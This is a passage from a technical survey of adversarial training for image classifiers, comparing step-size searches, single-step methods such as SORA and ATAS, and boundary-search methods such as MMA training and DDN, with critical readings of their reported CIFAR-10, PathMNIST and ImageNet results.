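where s is the slope at the start and c is a small constant. With c = 0.1, the loss at a = 8 would have to be at least 1.32, so the search rejects that length and halves it. At a = 4 the requirement is 1.16, and the loss of 1.64 passes. Backtracking accepts the first length that is good enough, which may not be the best one. If it had started at a = 6, the requirement would have been 1.24, exactly the loss there, and it would have stopped at a loss 0.40 lower than at a = 4.

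These tests need only forward passes. An FGSM training update takes two forward and two backward passes. The grid adds four forward passes, since the gradient computation already gives the loss at a = 0, and backtracking adds two in this example. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, the totals are 6 units for FGSM, 8 for backtracking, 9 for two-step PGD and 10 for the grid. So the grid takes slightly more computation than a second gradient step, which could also change direction. In ten-step PGD, four tests at every step would add 40 forward passes and roughly double the total computation.

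### The clean input as a candidate

The grid includes a = 0, the clean input, so the search can never return an abnormal adversarial example, one whose loss is below the clean loss. Backtracking gives the same guarantee if it starts at the clean image and returns that image when every test fails.

Two details can weaken the guarantee. With a random start, a step of length zero gives the random point, not the clean image, so checking the clean image takes another forward pass. Batch normalisation can also make the loss in the weight update differ slightly from the loss measured when comparing step lengths.

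Even when the guarantee holds, the loss that the search finds may be far below the maximum. Suppose that training has distorted the loss so that it reaches a peak of 3 at a = 1 but is below 1 at a = 2, 4, 6 and 8. The grid search then returns the clean image, whose loss is 1, and misses the peak. The loss may be higher still in other directions, which no search along this line can explore.

When the search returns the clean image, the weight update is an ordinary training step on that image and doesn't target the loss peak that the search missed. This does little harm if it happens to a few images in each batch. If it happens to most of them, adversarial training turns into ordinary training, which produces accurate models with no robustness (92.9% clean accuracy and 0.0% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, in *SORA*'s experiments). Including the clean input in the search keeps the model from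 training on abnormal examples, which can distort the loss surface further, but it doesn't find the examples that would repair the model. Recording the share of images for which the search returns a = 0 takes almost no computation, and a rising share is a warning that the search is failing.

Some evidence suggests that checking points along the line isn't enough. Kim and colleagues proposed a single-step method that divides the step into equal fractions and, as *SORA* describes it, uses the fraction at which the model's accuracy is lowest. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) compared this method with FGSM from a random start, using a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. On CIFAR-10, Kim's method raised clean accuracy from 83.99% to 88.83% but lowered accuracy against AutoAttack from 42.95% to 37.06%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 59.35% to 71.03%,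 while accuracy against AutoAttack fell from 19.73% to 1.09%. Training also took almost three times as long. A search that often returns very short perturbations would be expected to produce high clean accuracy and low robustness, but Huang and colleagues don't report which lengths the method chose.

### Backtracking inside PGD training

*Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* put a backtracking search inside ten-step PGD training on MNIST. At each step, it moves along the raw gradient p and halves the step size α until

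L(x′ + αp) ≥ L(x′) + 0.0001·α·‖p‖²

where x′ is the current altered image. With such a small constant, almost any increase in the loss is enough. The comparison is with the current point, and the clean input is never a candidate. Even so, a run that started at the clean image and only ever went up would finish above the clean loss. The printed condition doesn't quite ensure this, because it tests the point before projection, and moving the point back into the box could undo the increase.

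The experiment used backtracking in training, in the attack on the finished model, or in both.

| Training search | Accuracy against PGD | Accuracy against PGD with backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.33% | 86.09% |
| PGD with backtracking | 88.71% | 88.00% |

Backtracking made the attack slightly stronger, and training with it improved robustness by 1.4 points against the plain attack and 1.9 points against the backtracking attack. But this is one small experiment on MNIST, and the baseline looks weak, since a PGD-trained MNIST model elsewhere in the same paper reaches 94.89% accuracy against a ten-step attack. The two set-ups may differ, but a better fixed step size could plausibly have helped as much as the line search.

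The paper calls backtracking impractical for adversarial training because it requires computing the loss repeatedly, and uses the result mainly to motivate a learned replacement.

### A learned optimiser

The replacement is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one search step to the next. It handles each pixel separately. At every step, it takes in the pixel's gradient and a memory of ten numbers, then outputs a signed move and an updated memory. All pixels share the same 120 weights, but each has its own memory, so two pixels with the same current gradient can move by different amounts.

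The network has no constant terms, so a zero gradient and an empty memory produce no movement. With constant terms, it could keep changing a pixel that had already reached its best value. The optimiser trains alongside the classifier to maximise a weighted sum of the losses over its ten steps. Step t has weight t, so the final loss matters most, but raising the loss early also increases the sum.

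Against a PGD-trained VGG-16 (an older type of image classifier) on CIFAR-10, ten steps of the learned optimiser lowered accuracy almost as much as 100 steps of PGD. Accuracy was 41.07% after ten learned steps, compared with 42.32% after ten PGD steps and 40.75% after 100.

In training, the gains were about 0.3 to 2.1 points. Each figure in the table is the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks tested, taken from the worst of five training runs.

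| Dataset and network | PGD training | Learned optimiser | TRADES | TRADES with learned optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 94.28% | 95.51% | 95.50% | 95.80% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 40.75% | 42.89% | 45.95% | 47.23% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 45.13% | 45.98% | 52.68% | 54.11% |

An epoch on VGG-16 took 268.5 seconds with the learned optimiser, compared with 122.2 for PGD training. The optimiser's 120 weights need almost no computation, but training them adds work at every search step. The paper doesn't report a fairer baseline that spends the same time on a longer PGD search. It tests with PGD and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, but not with AutoAttack. Adversarial images from other models were less effective than direct attacks, so there is no obvious sign of gradient masking.

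### Step sizes from the gradient norm

Huang and colleagues looked for a step length that needs no extra passes. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, sorted the training images by the average length of their input gradients, and then trained a new model with a step long enough to cause catastrophic overfitting. The loss surface became distorted first around the tenth of images with the longest gradients, and its highest point there was in the middle of the allowed range. When they trained models on subsets of the images and increased the step length, the models trained on images with long gradients also collapsed first.

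Their method, ATAS, therefore takes shorter steps on images with longer gradients:

v ← 0.5v + 0.5‖g‖₂²

α = γ/(c + √v)

Each image has its own running average v, which carries over from epoch to epoch. On CIFAR-10, c = 0.01 and γ/c, the upper limit on the step, is 16/255. An image whose gradient has a steady length of 0.01 therefore gets a step of 8/255, and one with a steady length of 0.03 gets 4/255.

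The gradient norm is only a proxy for curvature, and it could be misleading. In the worked example, doubling the slope to 0.8 with the same curvature would increase the best length from 3.33 to 6.67, but ATAS would shorten the step. The rule makes sense only if images with steeper losses also tend to have much more sharply curved losses. Huang and colleagues' sorting experiment suggests that they do, at least when training is about to collapse.

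How step lengths vary among images seems to matter, as well as their average. A WideResNet trained with a random start and adaptive steps averaging 10.8/255 didn't collapse, while the run with a shorter, fixed step of 8/255 did.

A short step from a random start can't reach much of the box, so ATAS starts from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch, as ATTA does. Short steps can then add up over several epochs. ATAS and ATTA differ only in step size, so comparing them is the best test of the step-size rule. Huang and colleagues report the following accuracies against AutoAttack.

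| Dataset, network and radius | ATTA | ATAS | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | 42.51% | 45.38% | 45.97% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, 8/255 | 46.84% | 48.72% | 51.27% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 8/255 | 21.03% | 22.62% | 23.04% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 2/255 | 45.00% | 46.01% | Not tested |

On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, ATAS came within 0.6 points of ten-step PGD in about a quarter of the time (0.30 hours versus 1.23). For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues shrank each stored perturbation to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged it again when needed, which cuts the storage to about 16 GB at four bytes per number.

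However, *SORA* reran ATAS on CIFAR-10 with the same stated constants, and the resulting ResNet-18 reached only 38.06% accuracy against AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 87.23%, compared with 81.22% for Huang and colleagues, so the rerun's training attack was evidently much weaker. The training schedule or the code could explain this, but a seven-point gap in accuracy against AutoAttack makes the method's advantage uncertain.

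A 2025 method by Zhao, Ding and colleagues instead sets each image's step length from the similarity between its random starting noise and its gradient. The step adds to the noise at pixels where the noise and gradient point in the same direction, but first has to cancel it where they point in opposite directions. The same step length can therefore leave one image much further from its clean version than another.

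### Overfitting to one length

*SORA* (2026) begins by testing collapsed models with FGSM steps of different lengths. The accuracies below compare a collapsed model trained on CIFAR-10 with steps of 8/255 and a healthy model trained with the paper's own method.

| FGSM step at test time | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed model | 38.17% | 91.33% | 58.07% | 49.33% | 41.18% |
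| Healthy model | 69.41% | 63.95% | 51.78% | 40.40% | 32.92% |

The healthy model does steadily worse as the step grows. The collapsed model does worse at 3/255 than at 17/255, and it does better at 5/255 than on clean images. A line search would find the weak spot at 3/255 that a full step misses.

The paper calls this "epsilon overfitting" and argues that it arises when the training perturbations are large and vary too little in length or direction. The model can then lower the loss only where the perturbations land and leave it high elsewhere. The term is slightly misleading, since the highest accuracy in the table is at 5/255, not near the training length, although the peak does move to longer steps when the training radius is larger.

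A fixed step length can't be the whole cause, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion's corner-only PGD training stayed robust. Its ten-step search could still change direction where the loss surface curved, which FGSM can't do with a single step.

### Measuring curvature with two existing gradients

Single-step training already computes two gradients. The first, g, is taken with respect to the input at the starting point and sets the attack's direction. The second is taken with respect to the weights at the altered image. Continuing that second backward pass through one more layer also gives g′, the gradient with respect to the altered image, with almost no extra computation. The paper's PertAlign measure is the cosine of the angle between g and g′.

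Its link to curvature follows from a short expansion. If the attack moves by α in direction v, then

g′ ≈ g + αHv

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The part of Hv that is parallel to g only changes the gradient's length, while the perpendicular part turns it. For small steps,

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2)·‖h⊥‖²

where h⊥ is the perpendicular part of Hv/‖g‖. Unlike GradAlign, PertAlign needs no additional backward pass, and it measures the turn in the direction of the attack, where the curvature is usually higher than in a random direction.

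In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches (an eighth of an epoch) before the model's accuracies against FGSM and PGD visibly separated. GradAlign fell at the same time as PertAlign, but the number of abnormal adversarial examples rose only after the accuracies had separated.

PertAlign alone isn't enough to choose a step length, because it doesn't measure curvature unless that curvature changes the gradient's direction. For a one-pixel image with the loss in the worked example, the cosine is 1 at every length below 3.33 and −1 at every length above it. The step-size rule therefore uses a related quantity, the ratio of two slopes.

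### SORA's step-size rule

Let p = sign(g). The slope of the loss along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ after a step of length α. If the loss is quadratic along the line, the slope changes at a constant rate, so these two values show where it reaches zero:

α* = α/(1 − r), where r = p·g′/‖g‖₁

In the worked example, the slope is 0.4 at the clean image and 0.4 − 0.12 × 8 = −0.56 at the full step. So r = −1.4 and α* = 8/2.4 = 3.33, which is exactly the step length where the loss peaks. If r is 1 or more, the loss is not bending downwards, and the rule gives the longest step allowed.

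Using this answer on the same image would mean taking a trial step, computing a gradient there, and then computing another gradient for the weights at the corrected point. That is as much computation as two-step PGD. SORA avoids it by using the measurement on the next batch:

1. Add uniform noise of up to ε to each pixel and compute g there.
2. For each pixel value, draw a step length at random between 0 and α*, and move by that length in the direction of p.
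3. Clip to the valid pixel range, then run the usual forward and backward pass, which gives both the weight update and g′.
4. Update a running average of the slope ratio, v ← 0.95v + 0.05r.
5. Set the next step limit to α* = min(2ε, α₀/(1 − v)), or to 2ε if v is 1 or more.

The paper argues that the weights change little between batches and that the collapse affects all images together, so one average ratio should work for the next batch. Using one ratio gives up the main advantage of a line search, the ability to choose a different step length for each image.

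The rule also replaces the previous step length in the numerator with a constant, α₀ = 0.02, or 5.1/255. This makes the formula inexact, but it corrects itself, because long steps lower the slope ratio, which shortens the next steps, and short steps do the opposite. Ignoring the random start, if every image had the loss in the worked example, the limit would settle at about 5.8/255. The average step would be half that, 2.9/255, close to the best length of 3.33/255.

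At ε = 8/255, the limit stays at its cap of 16/255 as long as v is at least 0.68. The rule therefore lowers the limit only when the slope at the altered images falls below about two thirds of the slope at the start.

SORA doesn't clip perturbations to the box. When the limit is at its cap, a pixel can move by up to 3ε, and the root-mean-square change is about 1.3ε. Like N-FGSM, it therefore trains on images outside the perturbation set. Some of its stability may come from this wider noise.

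### What the adaptive step contributes

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the longest allowed step in all but a few early batches. A fixed limit of 2ε would have done almost the same thing, so the CIFAR-10 results don't show whether the adaptive rule helps. PathMNIST, a dataset of small microscope images of colorectal tissue, is a better test because the step limit changed constantly during training. The table compares SORA with N-FGSM and two-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

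| Dataset and network | N-FGSM clean | N-FGSM AutoAttack | SORA clean | SORA AutoAttack | Two-step PGD AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 79.05% | 43.95% | 79.90% | 43.83% | 42.30% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 53.43% | 21.75% | 54.74% | 21.56% | 20.72% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 48.47% | 16.58% | 54.59% | 14.31% | Not tested |
| ImageNet-100, PreActResNet-18 | 49.38% | 15.52% | 57.26% | 18.56% | Not tested |
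| PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 74.86% | 1.90% | 84.88% | 35.54% | 40.84% |

SORA and N-FGSM were almost equally robust on the two CIFAR datasets. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM lost nearly all its robustness, while SORA kept much of its own. The Tiny-ImageNet result is an exception to the paper's claim that SORA matches or beats the best single-step methods in every setting. N-FGSM was also more robust on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, with 29.23% accuracy against ten-step PGD compared with SORA's 27.12%, though SORA's clean accuracy was 6.5 points higher.

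On PathMNIST, adapting SORA's average step length helped far more than varying the length from pixel to pixel. The full method reached 45.56% accuracy against ten-step PGD. This fell to 17.23% without the adaptive step size, but only to 45.35% without the random step length for each pixel. The second result fits poorly with the epsilon-overfitting account, according to which varied lengths should provide much of the benefit. It doesn't refute the account, because the random start still varies the perturbations.

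The paper also stresses that SORA uses the same settings on every dataset. But α₀ and the averaging rate were chosen on PathMNIST, where SORA's advantage over N-FGSM is largest. Raising α₀ from 0.02 to 0.05 on that dataset lowered SORA's accuracy against PGD from 45.56% to 19.90%. In the main comparison, the competing methods used settings from their own papers. Tuning those settings on PathMNIST raised N-FGSM's accuracy against PGD from 18.84% to 37.08%. With tuning, ELLE, a method that penalises curvature, reached 44.21%, about the same as SORA, but it takes twice as long to train and uses three times the memory.

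SORA needs no more passes than FGSM with a random start, and it stores no perturbations between batches. Two-step PGD needs one more forward and backward pass per update. On PathMNIST, two-step PGD training gave 5.3 points higher accuracy against AutoAttack than SORA, even though its steps were only 4/255 each and began at a random point. Ten-step PGD reached 50.70%. A better step length can keep single-step training from collapsing on a dataset like this, but recomputing the gradient, and so the direction, still gives a more robust model.

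## Searching outward for the decision boundary

PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed distance of the clean image. Another group of methods looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and trains on the image at that point. The two inner problems are

fixed radius: maximise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

boundary search: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model misclassifying x + δ

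The length of the shortest successful perturbation is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Ding, Sharma and colleagues argue in *MMA Training* (2018) that no single radius suits every image, because some are much more ambiguous than others. A boundary search gives each image its own radius, which changes as the model learns.

Finding the exact distance to the decision boundary would determine whether an adversarial example exists within ε, so the hardness results for finding the exact maximum also apply here. Practical searches therefore return a misclassified point that may not be the nearest one. Any error overestimates the distance, which makes the model look more robust than it is, as PGD's errors do.

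### Bisection along a ray

Once an attack has found a misclassified point, a radial search keeps the direction from the clean image to that point and looks for the place on the line where the prediction changes. Bisection does this by testing the midpoint and keeping the half whose ends have different outcomes.

For example, suppose the model is right at distance 0 and wrong at distance 8, in units of 1/255, and its prediction changes at distance 5.3.

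| Distance tested | Prediction | The change lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Right | 4 and 8 |
| 6 | Wrong | 4 and 6 |
| 5 | Right | 5 and 6 |
| 5.5 | Wrong | 5 and 5.5 |

Each test takes one forward pass and halves the interval, so ten tests narrow it from 8 to about 0.008. A line search over the loss would need many more tests for that precision, but it would be looking for the point of highest loss rather than the decision boundary.

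Bisection always finds a crossing, but not necessarily the first one. Suppose the model is also wrong between distances 2 and 3. The search tests distance 4 first, where the model is right, so it discards everything below 4 and misses the nearer failure. This happens in collapsed models, such as the one in *SORA*'s experiments that resisted FGSM steps of 5/255 much better than steps of 3/255.

The nearest boundary point may also lie in another direction. The linear classifier from earlier has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a score of 0.60. Along the ℓ∞ attack's direction, (−1, 1, −1), the prediction changes once every coordinate has moved by 0.171, which is a Euclidean distance of 0.297. The nearest boundary point in Euclidean distance is 0.262 away, in the direction opposite to the weight vector. Bisection along the attack's direction would miss this point because it changes only the perturbation's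 length.

### Why lowering the loss at the boundary moves it

Ding and colleagues' max-margin adversarial (MMA) training tries to directly increase each image's distance to the decision boundary, which they call the margin. This distance is found by a search, so it isn't obvious how to differentiate it with respect to the weights.

Let G be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. G is negative when the model is right and zero at the boundary. Suppose that along some ray G(a) = 0.5a − 3, which puts the boundary at a = 6. If a weight update lowers G at that point by 0.4 and leaves the slope alone, the boundary moves out to 6.8. In general, the distance grows by roughly the drop in G divided by the slope. For a smooth model with a unique shortest perturbation δ*, the exact statement is

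∇θ d = −C · ∇θ G(x + δ*)

where d is the distance and C is a positive number. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, which the argument needs.) So gradient descent on the loss at x + δ* is gradient ascent on the distance. For ReLU networks, which aren't smooth, Ding and colleagues prove a weaker result, that some direction in the weights lowers the loss at δ* and increases the distance.

Lowering the loss anywhere else has no such guarantee. In the same example, G is 1 at a = 8. Changing the function to G(a) = 0.2(a − 5) lowers G there to 0.6, which is an improvement when training at a radius of 8, but it also moves the boundary in from 6 to 5. Ding and colleagues show that training at a fixed radius ε raises a lower bound on the distance to the boundary if ε is smaller than that distance, but only an upper bound if ε is larger.

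This suggests that a large fixed radius should cause trouble early in training, when most distances to the decision boundary are still short. In their experiments, PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 failed, with 10.9% clean accuracy. When they raised the radius gradually from zero over the first 50 epochs, the model reached 58.4% accuracy on clean images and 41.1% against attacks at 8/255.

### The MMA procedure

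For each batch, MMA training works as follows:

1. Classify the clean images. Any image that the model gets wrong goes to the weight update without a perturbation.
2. For each remaining image, run PGD with a radius equal to that image's distance in the previous epoch.
3. If the model still gets the result right, bisect outward along the same direction. If it gets the result wrong, bisect back towards the clean image.
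4. Store the new distance for the next epoch. If it is below a cap, d_max, train on the boundary image.

A misclassified image is already on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so the shortest perturbation that causes an error has length zero and there is no distance to increase. PGD training would still perturb it.

On CIFAR-10, steps 2 and 3 use ten PGD steps and ten bisection tests. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, bisection adds about a third to the search's computation. The method needs very little storage because it keeps one number per image (about 200 kB for CIFAR-10), not a whole perturbation.

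For stability, the search replaces G with a smooth version that reaches zero when the correct class has a probability of exactly one half. The search can therefore stop before the real boundary. For example, if the correct class has a probability of 0.5 and the other two have 0.3 and 0.2, the model still classifies the point correctly, but the search counts it as a success. Every point where the smooth version is exactly zero also has the same cross-entropy loss, ln 2 (about 0.69), whereas an example at a fixed radius can have a much higher loss.

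When the model classifies an image correctly, the training loss gives a weight of 1/3 to the clean image and 2/3 to the boundary image. An image whose distance to the boundary exceeds d_max contributes only its clean term. Ding and colleagues added the clean term because, without it, the loss became so flat around each image that PGD struggled to find the boundary. One model trained without it had 53.7% accuracy against direct PGD attacks at 8/255, but 46.3% when they also attacked it with perturbations computed on other models.

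### What MMA training achieves

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ perturbation. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all ten direct PGD attacks and all 310 transferred from other models.

| Training | Clean accuracy | At 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, radius 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| PGD, radius 12/255 | 77.86% | 63.88% | 48.22% | 18.67% |
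| PGD, radius 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, cap 20/255 | 86.56% | 66.92% | 46.89% | 16.55% |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% |

The best argument for MMA training is how the model trained with its largest cap compares with the one PGD-trained at 12/255. The two are similarly robust at 8/255 and 16/255, but the MMA model is 6.5 points more accurate on clean images. The cap also needs little tuning. Raising it from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4 points, whereas raising the PGD training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers it by 16 points, and PGD training fails at 24/255.

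At 8/255, MMA training shows no clear gain over PGD training with the same radius. The MMA model with the largest cap is 0.7 points ahead, but a second run with another random seed scored 45.95%, half a point behind PGD training. A downloaded TRADES model with about the same clean accuracy (84.92%) reached 52.92%.

The MMA models also show signs of gradient masking. At 16/255, the model with the largest cap had 30.0% accuracy against direct PGD and 18.9% once the transferred attacks were included. The model trained with PGD at 8/255 had 12.37% and 12.33%. Ding and colleagues don't think masking is the cause, because an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs never succeeded where PGD had failed, but they tried that attack on only 100 images. Their tests also predate AutoAttack, which could well lower the MMA figures more than the PGD ones.

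They also report that PGD training "gives up" on difficult images. With ℓ₂ perturbations, 37.8% of a sample of training images ended within 0.05 of the boundary after PGD training at radius 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. But the PGD model misclassifies 34.8% of clean test images and the MMA model 17.9%, and a misclassified image is assigned a distance of zero. Most of the difference is probably due to the PGD model's lower clean accuracy.

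### Growing and shrinking the radius

MMA training finds a direction first and a length afterwards. The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), by Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, changes both at every step. It starts at the clean image with δ = 0 and a radius of 1, and repeats:

δ ← δ + α·g/‖g‖₂

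r ← (1 − γ)r if the current image fools the model, otherwise (1 + γ)r

x′ ← x + r·δ/‖δ‖₂, clipped to the valid pixel range

The last line puts the image exactly on the sphere of radius r, even if δ is shorter than r. At the end, the attack returns the misclassified image with the smallest perturbation. Near the boundary, the image tends to alternate between being misclassified and correctly classified, and one increase followed by one decrease multiplies the radius by 1 − γ². With γ = 0.05, the radius then shrinks by 0.25% every two steps. Rony and colleagues chose 0.05 so that 100 decreases could shrink the radius from 1 to about 0.006, close to the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record.

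DDN needs few gradients for an attack of this kind. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, it used 100 gradients to find perturbations with an average length of 0.150. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has to search for the right weighting between a perturbation's length and its success, used about 36,000 and averaged 0.154. But 100 gradients per image is still ten times as many as a normal inner loop uses. To save time, Rony and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs and used DDN only for the last 30. They also limited the training perturbations to a length of 1.

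Their model had 67.6% accuracy against ℓ₂ attacks of length 0.5, compared with 56.1% for a model from Mądry's group. That comparison is probably unfair, because the rival seems to have been trained for ℓ∞ perturbations. Ding and colleagues list the downloadable models from Mądry's group under ℓ∞, and the MNIST one has the same clean accuracy (98.53%) as the model in Rony and colleagues' tests. Ding and colleagues' own comparison uses PGD models trained for ℓ₂:

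| Training | Clean accuracy | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, radius 0.5 | 89.10% | 65.61% | 33.21% | 11.25% |
| PGD, radius 1.0 | 83.25% | 66.69% | 46.08% | 26.05% |
| DDN, cap 1.0 | 89.05% | 66.51% | 39.02% | 16.60% |
| MMA, cap 1.0 | 88.02% | 66.18% | 37.75% | 15.58% |
| MMA, cap 2.0 | 84.22% | 65.91% | 45.66% | 27.40% |

DDN training's 11-point lead at a radius of 0.5 shrinks to about one point when the comparison is with PGD training that has the same clean accuracy. DDN training is still 5.8 points better at a radius of 1.0, though its network is also wider than the others in the table.

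### Single-step versions

A single-step method can look for the boundary along the FGSM direction. Kim, Lee and Lee proposed this after noticing that a collapsed model resists large perturbations while small ones still fool it. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, give the rule as

k* = the smallest k between 0 and 1 for which the model misclassifies x + kδ

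where δ is the full FGSM perturbation. In practice the method, often called SSAT, tests a few equally spaced fractions, but this rule for choosing among them is not the one that *SORA* describes. Suppose that the tested fractions are a quarter, a half, three quarters and one, that the model is wrong from a half onwards, and that the loss keeps rising. A line search by loss would return the full step, but SSAT returns half of it.

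If the model already misclassifies the clean image, k* is 0 and the model trains on the clean image, as in MMA training. If no fraction of the step fools the model, k* is undefined and a fallback is needed. Using the full step keeps such images in adversarial training, while using the clean image would drop them.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear and moves the input just far enough to cross the predicted boundary. With two classes and an ℓ∞ perturbation, the predicted distance is the correct class's score minus the other class's, divided by ‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of that difference with respect to the input. This distance is exact for a linear classifier.

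DeepFool training also collapsed, but differently from FGSM training. After an FGSM collapse, a new decision boundary appears along the perturbation direction, so short steps fool the model better than long ones. After a DeepFool collapse, long steps still work better, but the attack's perturbations have become too short to be useful. This could happen if training increases the gradient at the clean image without moving the real boundary. If the gradient doubles, for example, the distance given by the formula halves, and the attack stops halfway to the boundary.

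A boundary search therefore doesn't prevent catastrophic overfitting by itself. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli settled on a remedy that allows longer perturbations instead. They took FGSM with a random start and stopped clipping the result to the box, which raised accuracy against 50-step PGD at 8/255 from 43.57% to 47.56%.

### Stopping soon after misclassification

Friendly adversarial training finds the boundary using ordinary PGD, which it stops a set number of steps after the model first misclassifies the image. The idea is that an example deep inside the wrong class can be too hard for a half-trained model, while one just past the boundary is still useful. Allowing more extra steps brings the method closer to normal PGD training. If the attack never fools the model on an image, it runs for the full number of steps, so perturbations should grow as the model improves.

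The best evidence on early stopping in its purest form concerns a related method, sensible adversarial training, which stops as soon as the attack succeeds. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, tested a model trained this way with an attack that uses only predicted labels, so misleading gradients can't affect it. RayS works on the rays from the clean image to the corners of the ℓ∞ box:

1. Start with every pixel moving in the same direction.
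2. Reverse the direction for a block of pixels, and test the new ray at the shortest distance that has fooled the model so far.
3. If the model is right there, discard the change. If it is wrong, keep the change and use bisection to find the new, shorter distance.
4. Repeat with the other blocks, then with smaller and smaller blocks.

The printed algorithm swaps the two branches of the bisection. Step 2 saves many tests, but it assumes that a ray crosses the boundary only once, so RayS can miss a nearer crossing just as plain bisection can. Chen and Gu allowed up to 40,000 tests per image, far too many for training but acceptable for checking a finished model. The table gives their results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.031, about 8/255.

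| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | RayS | Average distance found by RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.4% | 51.1% | 54.0% | 0.038 |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.5% | 57.3% | 0.040 |
| Sensible | 91.9% | 62.1% | 42.5% | 0.029 |

RayS is slightly weaker than PGD on the first two models, as expected from an attack with so little information. On the third, it lowers accuracy by almost 20 points more than PGD does, which moves that model from first place to last. The model's apparent robustness was largely gradient masking. This is only one model, though, and two other defences in the same study that don't stop early lost even more (about 28 points each), so early stopping is not the only possible cause.

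### Weaker examples and the full radius

An objection to all these methods is that an attacker at test time can use the whole radius. For example, a model trained on an image at distance 3 from the original learns to resist changes of size 3, but the test allows changes of size 8. Supporters can reply that the boundary moves outward during training. Once the model resists changes of size 3, the next search finds the boundary at 4, so the training perturbation grows too.

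How far the perturbation can grow depends on the cap. SSAT, sensible adversarial training and friendly adversarial training cap it at ε, so they can only shorten perturbations that PGD training would have used at full length. MMA training can shorten perturbations for fragile images and lengthen them for robust ones. This fits SSAT's results fairly well. In the benchmark in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022), SSAT had higher clean accuracy than PGD training, but its accuracy against AutoAttack was only 32.2%, compared with 43.4% for PGD training.

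The ℓ₂ results show the same trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy within one set of experiments. With a cap of 1.0, MMA training is 8.3 points less robust at radius 1.0 than PGD training at that radius, but 4.8 points more accurate on clean images. Doubling the cap closes nearly all of the robustness gap, but clean accuracy falls to within a point of PGD training's. PGD training with a smaller fixed radius can therefore provide much of the clean accuracy gained by a boundary search.

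On MNIST, giving each image its own radius was unnecessary. PGD training with a single radius for all images, gradually increased to 0.45, reached 93.3% accuracy at a test radius of 0.3, against 92.6% for MMA training. At a test radius of 0.4, PGD training reached 87.3% and MMA training 85.2%. Ding and colleagues suggest that MNIST is too easy for individual radii to matter.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Moving the decision boundary from 2/255 to 6/255 away from an image increases the average distance but does not improve robust accuracy at 8/255. If the size of the attack is unknown, the average distance is a reasonable target and MMA training is a sensible way to increase it. For the usual test at a fixed radius, the evidence favours searching the whole radius during training.

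## The loss being climbed and the accuracy required

A search can cover the whole radius and still return a poor example if it climbs the wrong function. PGD training usually climbs cross-entropy because the weight update already uses it. But an attacker wants the model to misclassify the input, and the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy doesn't always cause that. Even with the right function, the designer has to decide how close to its maximum the search should get before the weights change.

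### Objectives for the search

Let z be the class scores at the perturbed image, q the probabilities they give, p the probabilities at the clean image and y the correct class. The search usually climbs one of these:

- Cross-entropy: −ln q_y.
- Divergence, as in TRADES: KL(p, q).
- Margin: the highest score of any wrong class minus z_y. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong.
- Targeted margin: z_t − z_y, for one chosen wrong class t.

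Suppose class 1 is correct, the clean prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the search has reached an input whose prediction is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The table shows the gradient of each objective with respect to the scores.

| Objective | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Divergence | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Margin | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin targeted at class 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

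Climbing the cross-entropy raises the score of every wrong class in proportion to its current probability, while climbing the margin raises only the closest rival's score. The divergence has zero gradient at the clean image, so the search has to start elsewhere. It also ignores the label, so if the model already misclassifies the clean image, climbing the divergence moves the prediction away from the wrong answer, possibly towards the right one.

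Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 increases the size of the margin without changing the decisions. AutoAttack therefore uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If class 1 is correct, the DLR loss is −1/3 for both (4, 3, 1) and (40, 30, 10).

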